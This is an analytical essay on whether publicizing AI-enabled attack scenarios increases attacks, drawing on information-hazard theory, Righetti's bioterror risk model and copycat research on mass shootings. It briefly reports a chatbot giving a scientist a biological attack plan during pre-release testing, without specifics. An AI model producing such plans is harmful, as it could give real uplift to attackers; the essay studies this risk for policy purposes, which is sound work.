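# Does publicizing AI-enabled attack scenarios make attacks more likely?

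## Publicity, imitation and information hazards

People who study the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) publish much of what they find, including descriptions of how an attack might unfold, results of tests on chatbots and accounts of users whom a company has blocked. Journalists report some of this to a wider public. Publicity here means any public account of a possible or actual attack. It can push companies and governments to improve their defences, but it can also reach someone who wants to carry the attack out. That worry is much older than AI. The criminologist Ray Surette (2022), in *Copycat Crime and Copycat Criminals*, quotes an editor who complained in 1828 that detailed crime reports gave "the novice in vice" the means of becoming an expert. Nobody has yet measured how publicity about AI misuse affects the number of attacks, so most of the evidence comes from older cases such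 as news coverage of shootings, suicide reporting, bioterrorism and software security.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, was testing a chatbot for an AI company before its release when it gave him a plan for a biological attack. He describes the episode in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), but asked the newspaper to leave out the specifics because he feared they might inspire someone. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also fears that such articles could help attackers plan. He speaks out anyway, arguing that companies cannot fix a danger if no expert has warned them about it. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, runs the *AI-Bio Workstream* and says it publishes on AI and biological threats only after experts have reviewed the material, because the publications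 could themselves create hazards.

### More attempts, more success, or a different attack

Publicity could make attacks more likely by leading more people to attempt them or by making their attempts more likely to succeed. It could also change only the method, target or date of attacks that would have happened anyway.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, estimates the chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic in a given year. The calculation multiplies the number of people who could make a dangerous virus without anyone stopping them, the share of those people who would try that year, and the chance that the attack spreads. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could do it at present, that far fewer than one in a million of them would try in any year, and that the yearly chance of an epidemic is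 about 0.15 percent. If AI systems became good coaches in both laboratory work and planning, the pool would grow to about 981,000 people and the yearly chance to roughly 1 percent. The ranges around these figures are very wide (0.15 to 13 percent for the 1 percent estimate), and the model does not include publicity. It does separate the share who try from the number who are able, and because the terms multiply, anything that doubled the share who try would double the risk at any given level of skill.

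Success depends largely on uplift, the ability an attacker gains from a tool or piece of information beyond what was already available. An alarming chatbot answer that merely repeats a textbook gives no uplift to anyone who already has the textbook. GovAI's *AI and Bomb Plots* counts only help of higher quality than plotters "could otherwise access". It treats the chance of detection separately, since AI could make a plotter both more skilled and harder to catch. Righetti makes uplift measurable; one threshold in the AI scenario is a randomised trial in which AI enables an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus.

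Publicity may change the form of attacks without making them more frequent, a possibility that the everyday word "copycat" tends to obscure. Imitation means an attempt whose idea, method or timing the attacker took from an earlier attack, real or fictional. Surette's test for a copycat crime requires that the offender encountered the earlier crime through the media, and that without the media "the occurrence or form" of the later one would disappear. Someone who would never have robbed a bank without seeing a film passes this test, as does a practised robber who borrowed a disguise from it, but only the first adds to the number of robberies.

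Surette's evidence suggests that the media mostly influence how offenders commit crimes, rather than whether they commit them. In surveys, about a quarter of adult offenders report having attempted a copycat crime. *Cause Or Catalyst* (Surette, 2013), a survey of 574 prison inmates, found that those with both real-life and media models were at higher risk of copying crimes, and concluded that the media act as "a rudder for crime more than as a trigger". These findings rely on ordinary offenders remembering and admitting what influenced them, and may not hold for a rare attacker seeking mass casualties. A survey of inmates also cannot measure how many people a film or news story deterred.

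Criminologists use the term "displacement" when offenders respond to crime prevention by changing their plans. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five forms, in which offenders switch the time, place, target, tactic or type of offence. Publicity could cause the same switches by making one method look more promising than another. Displacement can be benign, if the new crime does less harm than the old one would have, or malign, if it does more. A plotter becomes less dangerous if he drops a crude plan for an ambitious one he cannot carry out, but more dangerous if he finds a deadlier method within his reach. A finding that publicity only displaces attacks would therefore not show whether it reduces or increases harm.

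Contagion is a temporary rise in the rate of similar acts after one act or its coverage, and it can be detected only by counting acts across a population. Some researchers dislike the term. *Suicide and Youth* explains that it suggests a disease that leaves the "infected" person no choice, whereas imitation is a kind of learning. Both terms are useful, because a researcher can find contagion without identifying any imitators, and a proven imitator who would have attacked that month anyway doesn't add to the count. Most of the studies are about suicide. Research on other violence is scarce and contested, according to *Evolution and study of a copycat effect in intimate partner homicides*.

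### Idea, attention and data hazards

AI researchers take their vocabulary for the dangers of publishing from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. Bostrom classifies these hazards by what passes from one person to another, and three of the types matter most here.

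A family that keeps its biscuits in a cupboard with a combination lock can illustrate three kinds of information hazard. If the children have never thought of guessing the combination, a parent who remarks that a patient child could guess it creates an idea hazard, because the children can work out the rest from the general idea. If they already knew this but had lost interest, a new sign on the door reading "Do not guess the combination" creates an attention hazard by reminding them of the cupboard. The combination itself, written on a scrap of paper in the kitchen, is a data hazard.

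Attention hazards are the least intuitive of these because every fact involved may already be public. Bostrom argues that someone who wants to do harm must search through a vast number of possible methods, most of them poor, and that a defender who announces which threats are most worrying shortens that search. Convergence Analysis, a research group, gives the example of a person who reads about a risky technology in academic journals and warns national security officials, who would not have read the journals. The warning is well meant and reveals no secret, but it could raise the chance that somebody turns the technology into a weapon.

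One publication, such as a hypothetical report on a chatbot test, can carry all three hazards. Its title says that chatbots can help with a certain class of attack, which is an idea hazard for anyone who had not thought of it. A chart ranks well-known types of attack by how much the chatbot helped with each, which draws attention to the one at the top. An appendix reprints the chatbot's answers, which are a data hazard. Deleting the appendix would remove the data hazard but leave the other two. Relman's request to the newspaper went further, since readers did not learn which pathogen was involved, but they still learned that a chatbot had produced a plan.

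Google gave a common reply when it told The New York Times that the chats its model had produced contained publicly available information and were not harmful. If the information was public, that fairly answers concerns about data and perhaps about uplift, but not the concern that publicity draws attention to information that is already public.

Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* stresses that information can carry a risk of harm and still be worth sharing for its benefits. Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious the harms are, or weigh them against the good that information does. He adds that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. He also sets false information aside, so an article that exaggerates what a chatbot can do is not strictly an information hazard, though it could still tempt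 someone to try an attack.

### What gets published

The publications in dispute differ a good deal in what they give away.

A threat model describes who might attack, by what steps, and what they would need. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes threat modeling as finding "concrete plausible ways" in which people could use powerful AI to cause severe harm. A published threat model usually contains little technical detail, but it shows which steps the author thinks are hard. Righetti's, for instance, names the barriers that now stop most lone attackers. Defenders need this information to decide which barriers to protect, but an attacker could use it to decide where to look for help.

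Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI system can help with serious harm. The tester sets tasks that stand in for the worrying skill and compares the system's score with a threshold. Developers typically use the results to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, so for a long time the published results were mostly reassuring. Once a model crosses the threshold, developers use the same kind of document to announce that it can help. The results appear in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares these reports with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard with 28 criteria. Its designers wrote it because many reports gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of the tests.

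More detail would help those outsiders, but it also carries risks. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper about government AI safety institutes, warns that leaked test methods could help malicious users draw out the abilities being tested. Even a risk estimate alone might give them a reason to seek unauthorised access to a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* would address this by sorting results according to who may see them.

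A staged demonstration that something is possible can create an idea hazard even if it omits every detail, because, as Bostrom notes of the nuclear bomb, people are more likely to attempt something once they know it can be done. Incident reports also disclose that somebody has tried. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, as the physician Céline Gounder wrote in *Anthropic report* (2026). Other companies can learn from such reports what to look for, but a careful attacker may also learn what sort of behaviour gets an account blocked.

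News stories reach far more people than any of these documents, usually with less technical content and more drama. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (CBS News, 2026) brought Anthropic's report to a general audience. Bostrom has a separate term, evocation hazard, for the risk that a vivid account provokes a reaction in readers that a dry one would not. Fiction is also vivid, and it doesn't have to be true or workable, though a novel can convey a sound general idea through an invented plot. A single finding may pass from a test to a system card, then to a newspaper and a thriller, and it will tend to lose data and gain attention along the way.

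### How researchers look for an effect

Five study designs supply most of the evidence on whether publicity changes behaviour, and they answer different questions.

| Design | What the researcher does | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time series | Counts attacks by day, week or month and checks whether the count rises after coverage | Whether the rate of attacks moves with publicity |
| Natural experiment | Compares places or periods in which an outside event or a new rule happened to change the coverage | Whether the change in coverage caused a change in attacks |
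| Instrumental variable | Uses an outside factor that shifts coverage, but should not affect attacks in any other way | How many attacks a given amount of extra coverage adds |
| Case report | Traces what one offender read, watched, wrote and said | Whether that person borrowed an idea, a method or a date |
| Controlled trial | Gives a tool or some information to people chosen at random and compares them with the rest | Whether the tool or information gives uplift on a harmless stand-in task |

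A time series is the simplest way to look for contagion, but it is easy to misread. A war or an election may increase both attacks and coverage. A rise may also consist of attacks that would otherwise have happened later. In that case a dip should follow, so researchers have to keep counting after the peak.

Instrumental variables deal with the problem of the war or the election. Suppose an attack gets ten minutes of television coverage on an ordinary evening, but only six when an earthquake in a distant country fills the bulletin. In the following week, there are an average of 2.0 further attacks after ordinary evenings and 1.8 after earthquake evenings. Dividing the difference in attacks (0.2) by the difference in coverage (4 minutes) gives an estimate of 0.05 further attacks per minute on air. The earthquake works as an instrument because it has nothing to do with the attackers. If it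 also drew police away from their usual work, the estimate would be wrong. The estimate also concerns the amount of coverage given to attacks that have taken place, which is quite different from a warning about an attack that nobody has yet tried.

Case reports give the closest view of individual offenders, but they often misidentify copycat crimes. Surette (2015), in *Journalists do a poor job of correctly identifying copycat crime*, examined a sample of crimes that others had labelled copycats and judged that fewer than 40 percent were. Courts can also be given false evidence of copying. At the 2002 trial of Andrea Yates, a Texas mother who had killed her five children, the prosecution's expert testified that a television drama had shown a similar crime shortly before, and prosecutors suggested that Yates had copied it. The episode did not exist, and an appeal court reversed the conviction.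 Mohiyeddini (2026), in *When severe violence becomes a script*, concludes that resemblance is weak evidence of copying. Better evidence would be a dated change in what a person wrote, searched for or planned after seeing the story, if their earlier state of mind does not explain the change.

Case reports and time series can also support different conclusions and both be accurate. One attacker may clearly have copied another while the overall rate of attacks stays flat, as Mohiyeddini points out about research on mass killings.

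Controlled trials give the clearest answers, but mainly about uplift. Researchers can't expose people to frightening news stories and wait to see who attacks, so they have to study the attempt rate by counting real events. There are few to count in biology, the field that worries Relman and Esvelt most. The New York Times puts the number of biological attacks worldwide since 1970 at a few dozen, most of them small.

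## How publicity could change the number and success of attacks

Righetti's calculation is one version of a general formula for the harm from a kind of attack:

expected harm per year = people able to attack × attempt rate × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose that 100,000 people could carry out some attack, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, that one attempt in ten succeeds, and that a successful attack kills 5,000 people. The expected harm is then 50 deaths a year. This is a long-run average, and about 99 years in 100 would pass with no deaths.

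Researchers who study AI misuse divide the product in different ways. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) combines the first two factors into the frequency of attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) counts the attackers and then the attacks each one launches per year, because the same group can attack many times. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) splits the chance of success into stages that an attacker must pass in sequence. If three stages have chances of 50, 50 and 1 percent, an attempt succeeds one time in 400. Advice that made the first stage certain would raise that only to one in 200. The paper predicts a similar pattern in biology, where AI may help a great deal with information while the physical work stays hard.

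Publicity can push each factor up or down.

| Factor | How publicity could raise it | How publicity could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to attack | A data hazard gives technical content to people who lacked it | Companies restrict a tool or material after a warning |
| Attempt rate | An idea or attention hazard brings the attack to someone's mind | Accounts of failures and arrests put people off |
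| Chance of success | A data hazard fills a gap in an attacker's plan | Defenders fix a weakness or learn what to look for |
| Damage per success | An attention hazard steers an attacker to a deadlier method | Governments prepare treatments or emergency plans |

The factors also affect one another. Righetti points out that someone who expects a year of work and a 1 percent chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20 percent chance. That decision depends on the person's own estimate, so an exaggerated news story could also raise the attempt rate, although the extra attempts would mostly fail.

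### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the conditions under which publishing research helps attackers more than it helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after a dispute over GPT-2, an early text-generating model that its developer, OpenAI, at first declined to release in full. Both sides borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers routinely publish the flaws they find. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI.

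According to the paper, publishing knowledge adds little if attackers can easily discover it themselves or get it from each other. Publication also doesn't help people who cannot understand the knowledge or who lack the other skills and equipment they would need. Publication most helps people in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to have discovered it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researcher releases. Ready-made code helps people with little skill, while a new scientific insight may matter most to those who are already very capable.

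Researchers often defend publishing a risky paper by saying that another group would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest ignoring this argument when deciding whether to publish, because if every group relied on it, everything would be published. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

Similarly, a warning helps defenders a lot when it reveals an unknown weakness in a system that has many hidden ones, and very little when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology. Even a useful warning does no good unless a defence exists and people can put it in place. Programmers can often fix software within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet. Mechanical locks are harder to fix. When a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in hotels and office buildings in 2003, locksmiths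 called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the systems, building by building. Some viruses are even harder to defend against, because nobody has managed to make a vaccine.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often exploits weaknesses that, like flaws in locks, are harder to fix than flaws in software. When criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no patch can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

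Their account covers research that attackers could use, so it mainly concerns how many people are able to attack and how likely they are to succeed. It assumes a fixed set of would-be attackers, so it largely leaves out idea and attention hazards. The framework also doesn't establish how large any of these effects are, which would require quantitative evidence.

### A model of lone attackers and epidemics

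Righetti's model of lone attackers is the most detailed public attempt to supply them. In full it has six parameters. The first three give the number of people able to do it:

- how many people have the relevant education and enough money
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share of those would also overcome practical obstacles, such as being caught.

The fourth parameter is the attempt rate, which Righetti calls the radicalisation rate. The fifth is the chance that a release causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people (about 20 percent), and the last is the number of deaths in such an epidemic (about 2.5 million).

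Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, for people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and for everyone else who might try. Where two figures appear below, the second is for the scenario with good AI coaching.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
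| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26–33% | 26–33% |
| Attempts per million able people per year | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

With these values, the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.15 percent at present and 1 percent in the AI scenario, and expected deaths are 2,000 and 14,000 a year. The published figures do not multiply out exactly (0.15 percent of 2.5 million is 3,750) because Righetti drew values at random from each parameter's range, many thousands of times, and reports the middle of the results. The 90 percent range for the 2,000 deaths is 146 to 35,000.

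The last row of the table matters most for publicity. In the AI scenario, Righetti doubles the attempt rate for everyone without a biology PhD, reasoning that more people might be willing to try if they know AI greatly improves their chances. They could learn this from using the systems, from friends or from the news. If the attempt rates are held at today's level, multiplying the central values gives about 40 percent less risk in the AI scenario. A good part of the predicted increase therefore depends on people's beliefs about AI as well as its capabilities.

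Publicity aimed at the general public would also do more harm in the AI scenario than it does now. Biology PhDs probably already know that such attacks are conceivable, so a news story is more likely to give the idea to someone without a biology PhD. In the model, people without one now account for about a quarter of the attempts that could succeed, so doubling their attempt rate would raise the total risk by about a quarter. In the AI scenario they account for about 80 percent of those attempts, so the same doubling would raise the total risk by about 80 percent.

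Righetti ran a similar comparison for science and engineering graduates alone. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only their laboratory success rate, to 10 percent, and below 33,000 when he raised only their attempt rate, to one in a million. When he raised both, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year. That attempt rate is more than 30 times his estimate, so the comparison shows how the two factors combine rather than what is likely to happen.

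Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and entered their own numbers. Their median estimate for the chance of an epidemic was 0.1 percent a year at present and 0.6 percent in the AI scenario, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. This is close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning first, which probably moved their answers closer to his. They disagreed a great deal with each other, and in several cases one reviewer's range for a parameter did not overlap with another's. One expected AI to increase attempts by every group, while another thought any increase was too speculative to include, and two others made a similar point.

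*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) is a larger survey and a more independent check on Righetti's estimates. It covered 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters, who had not seen those estimates, and asked about epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Righetti thinks the 0.3 percent is higher than his own 0.15 percent partly because the survey counted every epidemic that people cause, including through laboratory accidents. In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues), respondents expected the risk of an outbreak to be only about twice as high if a laboratory trial showed that AI made novices five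 times as successful.

Righetti's report also leaves out some details because of information hazards. He gives few details about his 20 percent figure for the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, since that would mean discussing which viruses might spread. He offers more to some decision-makers on request, but most readers cannot check this figure as they can check the others.

### Estimating the attempt rate

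Righetti counts someone as attempting an attack if they put at least a month of effort into it during the year. Almost nobody does, and no such attempt has yet caused an epidemic, so he compares several indirect estimates.

One estimate comes from past cases. A database of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons lists 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. The researcher Rose Hadshar read the histories of groups that had sought such weapons and judged which of them might have tried to start an epidemic if they had been able to. From these sources, Righetti assumes two attempts by science and engineering graduates every 30 years, or about 0.01 per million people per year. He also multiplies the number of people who hold beliefs that could justify mass killing by the share of extremists who act on their beliefs. This gives a range of 0.00002 to 0.01 per million,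 which he treats as a minimum because it leaves out people with other motives. The forecasting survey produced much higher numbers. Two respondents implied that one person in a thousand would try in a year, and Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question.

Righetti also looks at other kinds of violence, but the report gives two inconsistent rates. Its main text assumes that attempts to start an epidemic are about as common as plots to assassinate a US president, which it puts at 32 per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. The appendix divides the same 32 plots by the adult population over the decades since the Second World War and gets one plot per 400 million person-years, or about 0.0025 per million. The appendix is correct. On that figure, the estimates from past cases and from assassination plots are both well below the 0.03 that Righetti uses for science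 and engineering graduates. Unrecorded attempts could account for the difference, but nobody knows how many there were.

Other researchers have not estimated the frequency of attacks any better. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives no value for the frequency of biological attacks and concentrates on the chance of success, which it describes as measurable in principle. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), which scores chatbots by how far their instructions could help someone make a biological weapon, takes its number of attacks from FBI data on mass murders in 2017, when there were 30. Righetti's model implies roughly a 1 percent chance of an attack in a year. His definition of an attack is much narrower, but a gap of about 3,000-fold still shows how poorly constrained the number is. Even for cyberattacks, which are common, Murray and colleagues found that experts disagreed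 much more about how AI would change quantities such as the number of attackers and attempts than about how it would change the chance of success.

Better experiments would do little to reduce uncertainty about how many people want to kill, since controlled trials measure uplift. Righetti expects this uncertainty to be harder to reduce than the others, although governments with private information may be able to do more.

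He does think media coverage could matter. He notes that terrorists' motives and methods come in waves, and that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. People with no link to a group carried out about half of the attacks. Heavy coverage of a newly discovered virus might set off several attempts at once, and a prominent attack might inspire copycats, as some studies suggest happens with suicides and public shootings. But he also cites a finding that COVID-19 did not seem to increase interest in biological weapons within Islamic State or al-Qaeda. The model includes no numbers for these effects, apart from the doubled attempt rate in the AI scenario.

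### How much defence would make up for more attempts

Even without knowing how much publicity raises the attempt rate, one can calculate how much risk the resulting defences must remove to offset the increase. If H is the expected harm without publicity, and publicity multiplies the attempt rate by m while nothing else changes, the expected harm becomes mH. If the defences that publicity prompts then remove a share d of that risk, the remaining harm is mH(1 − d). This is no greater than H as long as d is at least 1 − 1/m.

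Starting from Righetti's 2,000 expected deaths a year, the numbers are as follows.

| Assumed m | Expected deaths before new defences | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2,200 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 33% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 6,000 | 67% |

Every value of m here is an assumption. If m were 1.5, publicity would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, and defences would have to cut the new total by a third to bring it back to 2,000. If publicity also gave attackers useful information that made their attempts 20 percent more likely to succeed, the total multiplier would be 1.8 and the required cut would rise to 44 percent.

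Cuts of this size may be possible. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey by Williams and colleagues, includes a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic in that scenario at 1.25 percent, falling to 0.4 percent if AI companies guarded their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. That 68 percent cut would offset a tripling of the attempt rate. But defences count as a benefit of publicity only if publicity brought them about. If governments would have passed the same law just as soon without the warning, the law's effect is not a benefit of publicity. If the warning made them act a year sooner, the benefit is one extra year of the law's protection.

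Publicity can also save lives over the long run, because news fades while a law or a software fix may last. Suppose a burst of coverage raises the attempt rate by half for one year, and a defence it prompted then cuts the risk by 10 percent in each of the next nine years. Expected deaths over the decade would be 3,000 in the first year plus 1,800 in each of the other nine, or 19,200 in total, compared with 20,000 without the coverage. A cut of just under 6 percent in each of those nine years would be enough to break even. If the coverage instead spread an idea permanently, the figures in the table would apply every year.

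Attackers who get an idea from a news story could well be less skilled or less persistent than those who think of it themselves. If so, the risk would rise proportionally less than the number of attempts.

### Why counting attacks cannot settle the matter

These attacks are so rare that researchers would learn very little about m by counting attempts before and after a wave of publicity.

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing any particular number of independent events when only their average number is known. Insurers combine it with a random size for each loss, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies that combination to harms from AI. If one expects two attempts in 30 years, as in Righetti's estimate from past cases, the chance of seeing four or more is 14 percent even if nothing has changed, and the chance of seeing none is almost the same. Four attempts in the three decades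 after a famous warning would therefore look like a doubling but could be due to chance.

A real effect could also go unnoticed. If publicity doubled the rate, to an expected four attempts in 30 years, there would still be about a 24 percent chance of seeing two or fewer. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5 percent, researchers would have to see six attempts in that period before concluding that the rate had risen, and even with a doubled rate, the chance of seeing that many is only about one in five. A 50 percent increase would be even harder to detect. The Poisson calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. If they come in waves, as Righetti suggests, chance alone will produce clusters more often than this calculation predicts.

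All this assumes that someone records every attempt. American state and local authorities don't have to report every ideologically motivated plot they stop, and police may prefer to keep some quiet. Righetti found about eight public cases involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he consulted felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, the public record contains about 3 percent of the cases. Publicity can also raise that percentage, because an alarmed public reports more suspicions and journalists cover arrests they would once have ignored. If it rose from 3 to 6 percent, the public count would double even if the number of attempts stayed the same.

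## News coverage and later mass shootings and terrorist attacks

Mass shootings and terrorist attacks, unlike biological attacks, happen often enough for researchers to compare their timing with news coverage. Some attackers certainly imitate earlier ones. The gunman who killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut was inspired by the shootings at Columbine High School and Virginia Tech years earlier, according to The Trace (2023), a news organisation that covers gun violence. Researchers disagree about whether an attack also makes others more likely in the short term.

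### Do mass killings come in clusters?

The best-known evidence for contagion comes from Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*. They used a type of model that seismologists also apply to the aftershocks of earthquakes:

expected killings on a given day = background rate + N × (sum of the fading effects of all earlier killings)

N is the number of further killings that each killing directly sets off. The effect is strongest immediately after a killing and then fades exponentially. The researchers chose the N and the rate of decay that best fitted the data. They let the background rate follow a running average so that a slow change over the years would not be mistaken for contagion.

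The main data covered 232 American mass killings between 2006 and 2013, each with at least four people murdered. Each of the 176 killings that involved guns prompted an estimated 0.30 more on average (with a 95 percent range of 0.12 to 0.56), and the effect lasted 13 days on average. For 188 school shootings, the estimate was 0.22 more, also with an average duration of 13 days. The effect fades gradually, so more than a third of it would come after day 13. Mass killings of all kinds happened about once every 12.5 days, a daily chance of roughly 8 percent, and each one initially raised that chance by about 2 percentage points.

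Towers and colleagues suspected that national news coverage was responsible, since killings close together in time were no closer geographically than others, but their model contains no measure of coverage. They also found no significant contagion among shootings with three or fewer deaths, and suggested that these are too common to cause a sensation. But the data were too noisy to show whether smaller shootings are less contagious. The estimate of N for them was 0.28, almost the same as for the mass killings, with a range of 0 to 0.62.

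Lankford and Tomek examined the same 232 killings in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013* and found no short-term contagion. They compared the clusters in the real dates with those in 500 sets of random dates, and also compared killings that had received different amounts of public attention. They accepted that attackers might copy each other over longer periods.

Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018) reply in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* that this method could hardly have detected contagion. Lankford and Tomek had measured the share of killings that came within 14 days of the previous one. That share would be 69 percent if the dates were random and 71 percent under the contagion model. These figures are close because contagion produces more killings in the first few days and fewer after about a week, and the differences nearly cancel out by day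 14. The actual share was 71 percent, which is compatible with both. When Towers and her co-authors compared the gaps day by day, the contagion model fitted better than random dates, as it also did on 102 new killings from 2014 to October 2017.

But the other model in that comparison used a constant rate of killings, so anything that bunches killings together would have counted as evidence of contagion. James Alan Fox, a criminologist at Northeastern University, told The Trace that economic conditions could have this effect, and that school shootings happen only when schools are open. The 2015 study adjusted for seasons and weekdays where they mattered, but a running average can't capture every outside influence that lasts a week or two.

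Other researchers have found no clusters. King and Jacobson (2017), in *Random Acts of Violence?*, found that 323 mass killings between 2006 and 2016 were spread evenly over time. Within categories such as family killings and public killings, the time since the last one did not predict when the next would occur.

### Why the definition of a mass shooting matters

Fox and four colleagues studied only mass public shootings, in a 2021 paper that The Trace describes. They left out cases such as men murdering their families at home because most of these never reach the national news, and so should prompt few later killings if coverage spreads the idea. They counted stories in more than a dozen major newspapers, on several television programmes and from the Associated Press. Coverage jumped after public shootings, especially in the first three days, but the jumps did not lead to more shootings.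 The narrower definition leaves a small sample, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

In *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, Boyd and Molyneux (2021) applied one model to four databases and got a very different result from each.

| Database | What it counts | Number of shootings | Further shootings set off by each one | Of these, within two weeks |
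|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign, 2005–2013 | 3 or more people shot | 477 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Stanford, 1999–2016 | 3 or more people shot | 262 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Gun Violence Archive, 2012–2020 | 4 or more people shot | 2,669 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Mother Jones, 1999–2020 | 3 or more people killed, with stricter criteria | 92 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Their model does not specify how contagion fades, so it can detect slow effects that Towers and colleagues would have missed. But it uses a constant background rate, so a long-term rise in shootings can show up as contagion. About 40 percent of the shootings on the Mother Jones list happened in its last five years. That list probably comes closest to the shootings that make national news, and it shows almost no effect in the first two weeks, much as Fox found.

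The most recent work has not settled the dispute. *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing* (Hornberger, King and Jacobson, 2025) found no prominent contagion among public mass killings but some evidence of a subtle effect, according to a summary in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026).

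Diouane and Silver divided 200 public mass shootings from 1966 to 2024 by whether the attacker died at the scene. They estimate that each shooting whose attacker survived set off an average of 0.34 later shootings in which the attacker died, over about 20 days. They found that shootings in which the attacker died had almost no effect on later shootings in which the attacker survived. They attribute this difference to investigations and trials, which keep a surviving attacker in the news for longer. They present the results as evidence about an attacker's choice to live or die, rather than about whether shootings spread.

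The result is fragile. The model's starting assumptions limit every effect to between 0 and 1, so it could not have produced an estimate of zero. The 95 percent range of 0.09 to 0.81 is therefore little evidence that the effect exists. Over the full period, the model was also a poor fit for the shootings in which the attacker died, and it includes no data on news coverage.

### Using distant disasters to isolate the effect of news

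Jetter and Walker (2018), in *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings*, tried to separate the effect of news from everything else that makes shootings cluster. The two economists used disasters as an instrumental variable, in four steps:

1. They measured how much of each evening's *World News Tonight*, the main news programme on the American network ABC, went to segments with "shooting" or "shooter" in the headline. The average was 3.7 percent.
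2. They counted shootings in which at least four people were shot, using the Gun Violence Archive. There were 912 between January 2013 and June 2016.
3. They added up deaths from extreme temperatures and wildfires around the world for each day, and estimated how far such deaths pushed shootings off the programme.
4. They took only the variation in coverage that the disaster deaths predicted, and tested whether more shootings followed in the next seven days when predicted coverage was higher.

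They also allowed for the month, the day of the week, the long-term trend and the number of recent shootings. The month matters because this archive has more than one shooting a day in June, July and August but fewer than one every two days in January. Boyd and Molyneux assumed a constant background rate, so they would have attributed some of that summer peak to contagion.

Each extra percentage point of airtime, or about 18 seconds of a half-hour programme, led to an estimated 0.83 more shootings in the following week. The effect was clearest between four and ten days after the broadcast and disappeared by about day 12. Multiplying 0.83 by the average coverage of 3.7 percent gives about three shootings, which Jetter and Walker describe as 55 percent of all mass shootings in the period.

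That last step is hard to accept as it stands. If an average evening's coverage added three shootings to the next week, average coverage every evening would add about three shootings a day, but the actual number was 0.76 a day. The 55 percent makes sense only if one evening's coverage represents a whole week's. That is possible, because a disaster can dominate the news for many days, but the figure would then not measure the effect of a single broadcast.

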